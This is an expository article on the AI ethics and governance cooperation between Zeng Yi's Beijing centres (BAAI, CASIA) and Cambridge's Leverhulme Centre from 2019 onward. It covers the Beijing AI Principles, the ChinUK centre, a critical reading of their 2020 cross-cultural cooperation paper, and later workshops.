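# Cooperation between the Beijing Academy of AI's ethics centre and Western AI ethics institutes

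## How the Beijing centre and Cambridge began working together in 2019

In 2019 Zeng Yi, a computer scientist in Beijing, and a group of philosophers and policy researchers at the University of Cambridge began working together on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Zeng headed the ethics centre of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed non-profit research institute. The Cambridge group belonged to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), which opened in 2016. LCFI explores the short-term and long-term opportunities and challenges of AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight*. Between April and November 2019 the two sides held a workshop in Cambridge and launched a joint centre in Beijing. A joint paper followed in 2020.

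This was only partly a partnership between BAAI and Cambridge. Zeng held posts at two Beijing institutions, BAAI and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), and the formal agreement with Cambridge came from CASIA.

### Zeng's posts and the institutions behind them

Zeng is a professor at CASIA, a state research institute. Zeng's technical work there is on "brain-inspired" AI, which is software modelled on how nerve cells signal to one another. Zeng's ethics work developed alongside this research. The profile of Zeng by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists a project called Linking AI Principles, which compares the many ethics statements that companies, governments and institutes had begun to publish.

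BAAI is much younger than CASIA. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government announced a local plan in November 2018 to carry out the 2017 national AI strategy, and established BAAI as part of it. Its backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the facial-recognition firm Megvii. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is also the parent body of CASIA, Zeng's employer, which helps to explain why outsiders confuse CASIA with BAAI.

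Much of BAAI's early work was funding researchers. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, reports a plan to fund 300 scholars over three years at about $71,000 a year. Ding doubted that BAAI was contributing much to leading technical research, but explicitly exempted its work on ethics and safety from that criticism. Zeng ran that work from one of BAAI's two in-house centres; the other dealt with open data.

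Sources give different names for Zeng's BAAI centre. DigiChina calls it the Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety, the Cambridge profile uses "AI Ethics and Sustainable Development", and Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng* uses "AI Ethics and Governance". Zeng also directs a separate International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, hosted by CASIA. *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls Zeng "BAAI director", although the head of the academy was its dean, Huang Tiejun.

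| Institution | Who runs or backs it | Part in the events of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Science ministry, Beijing city government, universities, technology companies; Huang Tiejun as dean | Led the release of the Beijing AI Principles; attended the launch of the joint centre |
| BAAI ethics centre | BAAI; Zeng as founding director | Zeng's post at BAAI |
| CASIA | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng's employer; party to the memorandum with LCFI |
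| International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance | CASIA; Zeng as director | Lists the joint centre among its own initiatives |
| LCFI | University of Cambridge | Party to the memorandum with CASIA |
| China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance (ChinUK) | CASIA and LCFI; Zeng and Huw Price as founding co-directors | Launched on 4 November |

Zeng also sat on the science ministry's committee on AI governance, and so advised the government as well as studying the subject. From 2018 to 2020, Zeng was a fellow at the Berggruen China Center, which Peking University had set up in 2018 with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles. The fellowship project was to map the world's AI principles and ask how developers could apply them throughout a system's life. Zeng therefore had a link to a Western-funded institute before the Cambridge cooperation began, and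 people from Berggruen attended both of that cooperation's main events in 2019.

### The Beijing AI Principles

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the document that made Zeng known abroad, appeared on 25 May 2019. (Some accounts give 28 May, but Xinhua reported the release on the 26th.) The text published under the name of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance includes a note listing Zeng, "from Chinese Academy of Sciences", as lead drafter and BAAI as leader of the release. Peking University, Tsinghua University, CASIA, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent endorsed the principles on the day of their release.

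Seven of the fifteen principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. Much of the first group was common in Western codes of the time, including the principles that AI should benefit humanity and the environment, that developers should consider and try to reduce the harm their products might do, and that systems should be as fair, transparent and predictable as possible.

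One sentence covers both privacy and autonomy: "Human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights should be sufficiently respected." The text defines none of these five terms, and "sufficiently" is open to wide interpretation. The principles on use are a little more concrete, calling for informed consent and for ways to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens, so that users keep their rights. None of the fifteen principles mentions surveillance, policing or the state as a user of AI.

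The document's governance section differs most from other AI principles. Its principles encourage continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). They also call for cooperation across disciplines, sectors and regions, partly to "avoid malicious AI race", and name a guiding philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". Danit Gal, an associate fellow at LCFI, explained that phrase in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Zeng had told readers that it comes from the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which living things evolve together without competing. Gal thought applying this idea to AI was distinctive, and called the document's long-term outlook unique among the world's AI principles. The claim about its outlook goes too far, since OpenAI had published a charter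 about artificial general intelligence a year earlier.

Zeng told Xinhua that the principles reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", and that only global coordination could produce AI that was good for humanity and nature. Publishing them in English was part of this effort to start a dialogue. The technology news site TechNode pointed out that many Chinese researchers could read Western statements on AI ethics, while few people outside China knew that Tencent and Baidu had said anything on the subject.

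Western observers were mostly surprised by the text, then divided over how much weight to give it. The law firm CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019) quoted *MIT Technology Review*, which found the guidelines "remarkably similar" to Western ones and thought they might signal a willingness in Beijing to rethink its use of the technology. CMS granted that talk of privacy could easily be dismissed as disingenuous, given the government's record on surveillance, but was encouraged that Chinese policy circles were discussing privacy openly.

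TechNode was more critical. It rated the Beijing text above the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued days before, because the Chinese document dealt separately with research, use and governance and addressed superintelligence. It thought the drafters had probably written in good faith, but found the result hard to take seriously given the mass surveillance of certain ethnic groups. As examples, it cited Alibaba, a member of the endorsing alliance, which had that same month brought its "smart city" system to Shanghai with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras, and researchers with Chinese state funding, who had published models for identifying people's ethnicity in 2018.

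Two years later, *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a paper from the Berlin-based think tank MERICS, gave a fuller account of this tension. It argued that genuine concern for AI ethics exists in China alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling, and that the leadership sees no contradiction because it ranks security and stability above individual rights. On this reading, a scholar like Zeng could be sincere about privacy and still have no say over what the police did. That seems the most plausible view of the Principles, since they were not binding and their endorsers included companies that sold surveillance products.

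The Beijing AI Principles may have influenced national policy. In June 2019 the science ministry's governance committee issued its own principles, and Zeng was one of the main drafters. Gal found considerable similarity between the two texts, including a reference to "human-machine harmony". MERICS called the ministry's version the most official Chinese statement on AI ethics up to 2021. Zeng therefore gave Cambridge a partner with some access to the people writing policy, which made the cooperation more useful and less purely academic than it might look.

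### The Cambridge workshop on trust

Seven weeks after the release, on 11 and 12 July, LCFI hosted a workshop called Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI. Huw Price, a philosopher at LCFI, organised it with a Cambridge colleague, Yang Liu. According to the event page, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Cross-Cultural Trust for Beneficial AI (Invite only)*, good AI depends on several kinds of trust. Governments and technologists have to trust each other to regulate, and engineers and humanities scholars have to respect each other's expertise. People in different cultures see and discuss such trust differently, and the organisers wanted to find out where these differences hinder international cooperation. They also wanted to connect existing efforts at dialogue between China and the West. LCFI funded the workshop with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (another Cambridge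 institute, which studies threats to humanity's survival) and the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College.

The participants included Zeng, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of LCFI, Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute and Zhe Liu, a philosopher at Peking University. Others came from the universities of Bath, Hong Kong, Fudan and Keio (in Japan). The list of institutions included the Chinese Academy of Sciences but not BAAI, although BAAI's Principles were by then Zeng's best-known work.

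The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Scholars who work under governments that distrust each other have good reason to want this. Several participants said they had attended, or knew of, workshops on the geopolitics of Chinese AI from which the organisers had excluded Chinese participants. They said that at other events, people had raised "what should be done about China" as a main concern. The rule limits how these accounts can be used, because they can't be attributed to named speakers.

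It is impossible to tell how common this was, because the reports name no meetings and mix what people saw with what they had only heard about. Some exclusions may also have had ordinary reasons, since officials sometimes need to talk among themselves. Still, several people in a small invited group recognised the pattern, and being shut out of even a few meetings can lead a scholar to draw conclusions about the hosts. Both sides had misperceptions. Chinese scholars at the workshop remarked that people in China tend to picture the whole West as the United States.

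### The launch of ChinUK

The plan for a joint centre is older than both the workshop and the Principles. On the Chinese side, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published a notice on 24 April 2019, *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019). It described a China-UK centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences but did not name Cambridge. The centre's first two tasks would be to compare the world's ethical principles for AI and robotics, and to build technical models of safe and ethical AI. Zeng was already making such comparisons in Linking AI Principles and in the Berggruen fellowship. The notice presented China and the UK as "representatives of Eastern and Western culture and society respectively", which is a large claim for either country.

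By the autumn the British partner was settled. On Monday 4 November, at a ceremony in Beijing, Price exchanged copies of a memorandum of understanding with Cheng-Lin Liu, a vice-president of CASIA. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's announcement, *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), names Zeng and Price as the new centre's leaders and describes its purpose as exchange and collaboration between scholars in the two countries, but mentions no budget. Price, Yang Liu, Gal and Martina Kunz, all from LCFI, gave talks at a first joint workshop. Gal, whose assessment of the Beijing Principles was among the warmest in the West, therefore also took part in the cooperation.

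The two directors gave different reasons for it. Zeng gave a cultural one, saying the centre would "build bridges between Eastern and Western perspectives on AI", and so serve humanity, ecology and a "shared future of Human-AI Symbiosis", which echoes the Principles. Price's reason was more practical and did not depend on Eastern and Western philosophy having anything to teach each other. He argued that China would be a leader in developing AI, so its voice would matter as much as anyone's in deciding what to do about the technology, and that making AI safe would take collaboration between China and the West.

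Officials from both governments attended. A guest list from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance includes Anthony Myers, head of digital and cyber policy at the British Embassy in Beijing, and Xiuquan Li, deputy director of the science ministry's research centre for new-generation AI development. It also includes Zhe Liu of Peking University and Xiaojiao Li of the Berggruen Institute. The officials' presence suggests that neither government objected to the project, at least in 2019, but the agreement itself was between two research institutes.

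BAAI sent its deputy director, Gang Cao, as a guest, but it was not a party to the memorandum, and ChinUK was not formally a BAAI project. CAIML's *Yi Zeng*, a biography from a Vienna university, correctly places ChinUK at CASIA and lists the BAAI ethics centre as a separate post. BAAI was courting foreign researchers independently that autumn, with a conference that drew 1,500 people and more than 100 leading experts from China and abroad, and included AI ethics in its programme.

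## The 2020 paper and its argument that misunderstanding drives mistrust

In May 2020 the partners published their case for cooperation in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020). They argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding, relative to real disagreement about values, undermines trust between cultures. Three of the five authors, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu, worked at LCFI. The others were Zhe Liu of Peking University and Zeng, who listed the BAAI ethics centre and ChinUK as his affiliations, but not CASIA. BAAI was therefore named on the paper, although it had stayed out of the memorandum with Cambridge.

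### The steps of the argument

"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" begins with the reasons for cooperating. Cooperation lets one part of the world share its advances with the rest, and lets researchers pool what they know about safety. Without it, competing states and companies may spend too little on making AI safe. Search engines and self-driving cars also cross borders and have to work under many sets of rules. The paper defines cooperation as groups from different cultures and nations working together to develop, deploy and govern AI for society's benefit. This does not require one set of rules for everybody.

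*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* argues that the biggest obstacle to cooperation is mistrust, particularly between the United States and China. It traces this mistrust to worsening political tension and to a belief that Eastern and Western philosophy lead to irreconcilable values on matters such as privacy. The paper mostly questions that belief, arguing that Chinese, Japanese and Korean traditions differ from one another, that Western philosophy has changed greatly over time, and that people who assert a clash of values rarely offer evidence of how it affects the governance of AI. If part of the supposed clash is a misunderstanding, correcting it should come first, because only then can anyone see which disagreements remain.

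The authors expect some disagreements to remain, for example over the relation between the individual, society and the state, or over how closely the civil, private and military sectors should work together. But they think countries can cooperate anyway, partly because cooperation doesn't require agreement on everything. Different cultures may weigh the trade-offs of medical AI differently, so regional standards may suit health care better than global ones. Countries need common rules for weapons, because software that responds faster than people can judge might escalate a conflict that nobody wanted, and each state may still see a military advantage in building it. They also need common rules for systems that one region builds and another uses.

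People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, judges with incompatible theories of justice may all decide a case the same way without settling which theory is right. Sunstein thought that law, and plural societies generally, depend on such agreements. The paper's international example is the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states could never have agreed on if they had first had to resolve their ethical differences. This example is weak because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

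John Rawls's "overlapping consensus" is stricter than Sunstein's idea because each group must support the shared norm for its own moral reasons, though these differ between groups. The philosopher Charles Taylor applied this to human rights. Many Western philosophies give the human agent a unique place in the cosmos and Buddhism does not, but Taylor argued that both can ground the same rights. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think that finding such norms may be much more useful for AI than seeking worldwide agreement on fundamental values, as many proposals did at the time.

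### Privacy, social credit and the 2017 plan

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues use privacy as their main example of a value difference that people assume but seldom examine. They argue that the common Western view, that Chinese people care less about privacy and that China therefore regulates it laxly, may be out of date. By 2005 Chinese scholarship on information ethics was already growing quickly and drawing on Western work. In 2019 the Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps, and in November it banned 100 for failing privacy standards. In December the industry ministry listed 41 apps that had to change. Chinese observers made mistakes too, because they tended to equate the West with the United States and so overlooked the large differences between American and European privacy law.

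But all the enforcement in this account is against companies, while Western critics worry mainly about the state. MERICS noted in 2021 that China's emerging data rules restricted what firms could collect but left the government almost free to use citizens' data for policing and public security. The ministry that banned the apps also runs the police. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared Chinese and EU principles and found the same gap. They argued that Chinese citizens readily accept it because Confucian tradition teaches trust in the heads of state and family.

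That explanation is the sort of broad cultural claim that the 2020 paper warns against. Fung and Etienne note that people in Japan, which has a similar heritage, have relatively little trust in their government. MERICS cites a 2019 survey in which over 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition, so ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are probably right that many Chinese people value privacy. But a Western government deciding whether to trust Beijing would look at what the Chinese state is allowed to do, and any mistrust on that point would not come from a misunderstanding.

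The authors had a clearer error to correct in Western accounts of the social credit system. Western politicians and journalists had presented it as Orwellian, and many people believed it gave each of China's 1.4 billion citizens a score on a single platform. Scholars who studied it found many separate platforms, with room for different interpretations, and financial institutions issued most of the actual scores. Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, who had attended the Cambridge workshop, argued that many of the measures were meant to tackle problems such as fraud and corruption in local government. Other researchers pointed out that blacklists and widespread surveillance also exist in democracies such as the United States.

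This correction does not end the dispute. Someone can know that there is no single score and still object to government blacklists, and the paper offers no evidence of what happened to people on them. One of the articles it cites in China's defence ran under a headline describing fears about the system as "probably overblown" but predicting that it "will still be chilling". The authors grant that there are likely to be genuine reasons for concern. Their call for a better understanding of the system, so that people can discuss those concerns properly, is sensible but more modest than their thesis.

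The last case concerns one line in the national AI plan that China's State Council, its cabinet, issued in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) rendered the 2030 goal as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took the plan to mean that by 2030 the Chinese "will dominate the industries of AI". ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that the Chinese original refers to "a primary AI innovation center", which suggests leadership and progress more than dominance.

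The phrase in the Chinese State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), 世界主要人工智能创新中心, can be translated with either "a" or "the", because 主要 can mean "main" or "major" and Chinese has no articles. The first news reports translated it differently, and the split was not between Chinese and Western outlets. *China Issues Guidelines on Developing AI*, from the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, used "a global innovation center", and AP's *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* used a "leading world center". *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (Wang, 2017), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, used "the world's premier", so the alarming version was not a Western invention.

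The softer reading also comes from a less neutral source than it appears. The paper credits it to "Ying 2019" and, in a footnote, to participants in the Cambridge workshop. "Ying" is Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, listed in the bibliography by given name. In *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, Fu (2019) blamed American fears partly on a misreading of the plan and insisted that China wanted to be a global centre, not "the" only one. In the Chinese version of these remarks, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*, Fu (2020) quoted the plan's phrase accurately but then explained it as "one of" the world's centres (之一), words that the plan does not contain. Fu had first made the remarks at a Beijing forum in November 2019, on a panel with Schmidt. As a former diplomat, Fu may well know what the drafters intended, but also has a reason to calm American fears, and the 2020 paper does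 not mention this background.

The rest of the plan supports both readings. China's State Council admitted that the country lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and called for international cooperation on AI law and rules. It also described AI as a new focus of international competition, said China should seize the strategic initiative, and aimed to occupy the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI technology by 2030. Replacing "the" with "a" removes the suggestion that China meant to be the only leader, but China still plainly stated an ambition to lead, which is enough to worry a rival.

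### How far the evidence supports the thesis

The three cases show that people on both sides got things wrong, but not how much of the mistrust comes from these errors. The authors drew on a two-day workshop and a literature review, and they measured neither trust nor misunderstanding. They cite research from 2015 in which Americans and Chinese misperceived each other's traits, but that doesn't show that better-informed people trust the other country more. To test the thesis, someone would have to correct people's beliefs about, say, social credit and then see whether their trust rose.

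The paper also states its claim with varying confidence. The abstract says that misunderstanding matters more, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people usually suppose. The body says only that mistrust is "at least partly" a result of misunderstanding, and the summary on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) uses the same wording. Few people would dispute this weaker version, but the stronger one is hard to check because the paper never establishes how much weight people usually give to misunderstanding.

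Some of the sources of mistrust listed in the paper are disputes over conduct, such as the use of AI to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. MERICS reported that several video-surveillance projects across China required software able to detect Uighurs, and that AI played a large part in their repression in Xinjiang. Critics of this know what the government is doing and think it is wrong, so their objection does not come from misreading Chinese values.

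Chinese observers have comparable reasons for mistrust. The paper mentions a US deputy defence secretary who wrote of AI that "we want to be the threat", and a State Department official who in 2019 called China the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian". Chinese observers could understand both remarks correctly and still be alarmed.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge that power relations and political tensions probably create barriers of their own, but they leave these to later research. They also say that the workshop's participants could not represent the range of views in their regions. The first limitation matters more for the thesis, because they cannot rank misunderstanding against the other causes of mistrust without studying those causes.

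### Shared words and different meanings

The 2020 paper treats the overlap between the Beijing AI Principles and Western codes as a sign that the two sides are closer than they seem. Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, had warned in 2009 that if cultures agree on a norm but keep their separate justifications for it, the norm may become too "thin", with so little moral content that it hardly requires anything. The paper answers with an argument from the philosopher Johnny Søraker that a norm several traditions each justify in their own terms should be more robust than a norm with one justification, since it doesn't depend on everyone accepting the same philosophy. The paper agrees with Wong that it would be worrying if cultures agreed for reasons with little moral content, or if one culture used pragmatic arguments to force its values on others.

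This is a fair reply in principle, but Taylor's example shows at most that a well-grounded consensus is possible. It doesn't show which kind of agreement the AI codes represent. The list of undefined terms in the Beijing Principles, including "dignity" and "rights", looks closer to what Wong feared, because a government could endorse it without changing anything.

MERICS worried instead that the shared words have definite meanings in China that differ from the ones a European reader expects. Its example was the science ministry's 2019 principles, which Zeng helped to draft. On its reading, "human rights" there does not imply liberal democratic values, and "societal security" means stability and collective wellbeing as the Communist Party defines them. It also thought that "harmony" between people and machines might signal an intention to prepare the public for more monitoring by AI. This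 is speculative and fits badly with Zeng's account of harmony as living things evolving together, though officials who apply a text need not follow what its drafter had in mind. MERICS still recommended working with Chinese researchers, and thought that many of them sincerely wanted to overcome political barriers.

Fung and Etienne give a more concrete example. The EU's expert group and the Chinese ministry's committee both call for fairness, but the Europeans were thinking of individuals who might suffer because of their gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee wrote about reducing regional disparities and preventing data monopolies. The European group also requires AI to be fair, while the Chinese committee asks developers to eliminate prejudice as far as possible. Misunderstanding can therefore make two sides look closer than they are, which is the opposite of the effect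 the 2020 paper stresses.

Research from 2025 has not resolved this. Some of it uses Linking AI Principles, Zeng's keyword-sorted database, which now holds more than 100 sets of principles from governments, companies, research institutes and international bodies. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025), Younas, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used the database to argue that the world's frameworks converge on ten themes, including fairness, privacy, accountability and human dignity. Younas accepts that traditions reach these themes by different routes. Fairness, for example, might come from individual rights in one place and from Confucian social harmony in another.

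That is overlapping consensus, though not under that name. But Younas interpreted the keywords and did not measure agreement. Keywords are also not enough to answer the objections of Wong or MERICS, because two documents may both contain the word "privacy" and disagree on whether privacy limits the police.

The differences are easier to see when researchers compare methods of regulation. For the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that the EU model was built on rights, the American model on markets and voluntary frameworks, and the Chinese model on central planning and binding law. Binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the regulatory approaches Du counted in the Chinese documents. Such counts reflect what governments emphasise in writing, which may differ from how they behave.

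*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 Chinese and Western language models, using progressively harder ethical dilemmas and simulated answers to surveys of American and Chinese values. The models' values were unstable, neither group generalised well across cultures, and the Western models had a persistent American bias. A chatbot's answers are therefore poor evidence of what people in either country believe, and they cannot show whether misunderstanding causes the governments' mistrust.

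### Whether experts can move powerful states

Better understanding among scholars would achieve little if governments and companies ignored them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues address this with the political scientist Peter Haas's idea of an "epistemic community", a network of experts in one field. When experts in several countries reach a common account of a problem and their governments adopt it, negotiators at least agree on what they are negotiating about. During the Cold War, arms control specialists gave the United States and the Soviet Union a shared understanding of nuclear arms control. A network of ecological experts later helped coordinate national policies to protect the ozone layer.

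These are good precedents for the claim that experts can sometimes matter, even between enemies. But the paper's examples are all successes, so they don't show how often such networks fail. Its evidence from AI policy is weaker. It notes that 52 European experts influenced the EU's plans for regulation, and that the Pentagon adopted ethical principles in 2020 after 15 months of consulting Americans, but neither group was international. The paper treats the similarity between principles in different regions as evidence of foreign influence, although people who worry about the same technology might arrive at similar principles separately.

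The paper's best-known corporate example no longer holds. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse video footage. Some resigned, and over 1,000 scholars and researchers signed an open letter supporting the employees. Google decided not to renew the contract and did not bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

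In December 2022, however, Google won a share of the cloud programme that replaced that deal, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledges against weapons and against surveillance that violates international norms. The replacement policy has no list of forbidden uses. It commits Google in general terms to international law and human rights, and to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The protest had worked largely because Google needed its staff, and scholars in Cambridge or Beijing do not have that leverage over a company.

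Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, are a better test of whether experts can influence states. Academics and campaigners played a leading part in getting governments to discuss them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 2018, 28 countries supported a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one, and China supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing or producing them.

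More than a decade of talks produced no treaty. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. According to the article, experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding; the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

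## What the partners did together after 2020

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues ended the 2020 paper with a list of steps universities could take without waiting for governments to trust each other. They thought academics were well placed to take these steps because two scholars can work together even if each strongly criticises the other's government. People in industry or government often find it harder to speak openly.

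They wanted researchers from different regions to plan research together, for example by comparing people's hopes and fears about AI across cultures, or by checking whether the supposed differences over privacy are real. They thought it might be easier to agree on what to avoid than on what to aim for, since every culture cares about safety. They also wanted experts from developing countries to help study how AI affects those countries, and important documents to have several good translations so that scholars could compare nuances.

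The authors also wanted major conferences to move between continents, because travel costs and visa rules keep many researchers away. They asked governments to simplify visas, including for ethics researchers, whose work doesn't always count as skilled technology work. Finally, they proposed joint or exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs. The only such programme they knew of that focused on AI ethics and governance was run by the Berggruen Institute, where Zeng was then a fellow.

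### Two meetings in 2020

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Zeng's centre at CASIA, lists two talks at an International Workshop on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development among ChinUK's main activities for 2020. Danit Gal gave an overview of AI ethics in Asia. Adrian Weller, also of LCFI, spoke about fairness in machine learning and the need to look beyond "group statistical parity", a test of whether a system gives favourable results to different groups at the same rate. In that list, the centre doesn't call the event a joint workshop or mention any publication from it.

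The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran an online dialogue on 28 and 29 September that is much more fully documented. It was not a ChinUK or BAAI project, though ChinUK lists Zeng and Huw Price as contributors. The Royal Society's summary, published in April 2021, attributes nothing to individual speakers, so it is impossible to tell what Zeng or Price said.

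Participants discussed the state of AI research, the uses of AI in health and climate science, and trust. The most concrete comparison between China and Britain came from the pandemic. In China, people with mobile phones needed a health code to prove that they were healthy, and the government was responsible for protecting the data. Britain used a contact-tracing app designed to preserve privacy. The summary presents this as an example of the countries' different views on acceptable solutions. But people in China had to have the code, so its use is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

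The summary also compares ethical principles. Harmony is a focus of the Beijing AI Principles and a common idea in Japan, but it isn't a theme in Western documents. Japan was trying to build AI as a partner to society. In China, most people reportedly still saw AI as a tool, although some wanted a "symbiotic" society of humans and AI, which is also Zeng's position. Western attitudes could shift between seeing AI as a tool and as a competitor.

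Researchers disagreed over artificial general intelligence. Some thought brain-inspired models of empathy, an active field in China, could make AI safer. Others worried that talk about general intelligence would feed people's fears and threaten the benefits of existing systems. According to the summary, researchers from both countries were already working with LCFI on the long-term risks.

The dialogue produced a proposal, much like one in the 2020 paper, for research fellowships spanning science, ethics and philosophy, with an emphasis on early-career scientists. The summary doesn't commit either academy to paying for the fellowships.

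### The translation series

Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh founded the *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development* in 2021 and became its co-editors-in-chief. The series was based at Zeng's centre at CASIA, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. It lists five documents in two volumes. Volume 0 contains the Beijing AI Principles and the science ministry's principles of June 2019, both in Chinese and English. Volume 1 contains World Health Organization guidance on contact tracing, the 2020 paper in English, Chinese and Japanese, and a survey report on facial recognition and public health.

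The survey report, which BAAI's ethics centre produced with ChinUK, is one of the few pieces of work that formally connect the two. It was meant to show what the public thought about facial recognition in health care and to encourage developers to consider ethics when they used the technology.

This was a narrow selection. Zeng or a centre Zeng ran had a part in four of the five documents. None of them is a law or policy from a Western government, so a Chinese reader would have learned little about European or American rules. The series also left out China's 2017 AI plan, although the dispute over translating that plan was the paper's main example of why better translations mattered. The series page lists no volume after Volume 1.

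### The workshops of 2021 and 2022

When Price's term as co-director of ChinUK ended in 2021, ÓhÉigeartaigh took over the Cambridge side and Price became honorary director. On 4 December that year, the partners held a workshop on cross-cultural cooperation in AI. *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, lists the organisers as Zeng's centre at CASIA, LCFI, Tsinghua University's Center for AI Governance and a network that promotes AI for the UN's sustainable development goals. The workshop covered distrust, a lack of interest in other cultures and the difficulty of coordinating across regions, all of which the 2020 paper had also raised.

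Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh chaired another workshop on 9 December 2022, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*. Its speakers came from a wider range of countries than those at the 2019 meeting in Cambridge. They included Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat who had taken part in UNESCO's negotiations on AI ethics, Ang Tee Wee of UNESCO's Beijing office, and Arthur Gwagwa, a researcher at Utrecht University whom the organisers listed under South Africa. David Leslie came from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, and Michael Witbrock from the University of Auckland. Another speaker, Andrey Neznamov, chaired Russia's commission on AI ethics and worked for the Russian bank Sberbank. The organisers listed Gal and Samuel Curtis, of the think tank The Future Society, under the United States.

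The panel discussed which values countries share, which uses of AI are risky and how to build a network that includes everyone. The organisers put recordings of both workshops online, but the workshop pages mention no joint statement or paper.

CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) gives Zeng's affiliation as BAAI. The Beijing page instead lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Center for Long-term AI, and BAAI is not named among the organisers of either workshop. CSER's account therefore makes BAAI look more involved than it was.

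It's also unclear which event was the first in the series. On the Beijing page, the series runs from 2019 to 2022 and the last workshop is called the third. ChinUK's list includes the July 2019 meeting on trust and the 2021 workshop, so the July meeting is probably the first. The first could also be the workshop at ChinUK's launch in November 2019, which the centre called the first ChinUK joint workshop. CSER describes the series as annual and says the workshops built on the 2020 paper, which suggests that the 2020 workshop was the first. But that event had a different title, and counting it along with one from 2019 would make the 2022 workshop the fourth.

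### A new setting at the World Internet Conference

There is no public record of a fourth workshop in the series, though this doesn't mean that anyone decided to end it. Both sides had other partners. In April 2023 LCFI and the University of Bonn held a conference in Cambridge on intercultural approaches to AI ethics, according to LCFI's *Conference Proceedings*. That same month, Zeng was on the programme of another workshop, according to its brochure (Austrian Academy of Sciences, 2023).

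Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh later continued their work at the World Internet Conference (WIC), which holds a yearly summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. In 2022, WIC became an international organisation headquartered in Beijing. Its founders were a global association of mobile operators, two Chinese internet agencies, Alibaba, Tencent and a Chinese research laboratory. According to the state newspaper China Daily (2025), WIC's AI committee dates from 2024 and has three programmes, on standards, on industry, and on safety and governance. Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh co-lead the safety and governance programme.

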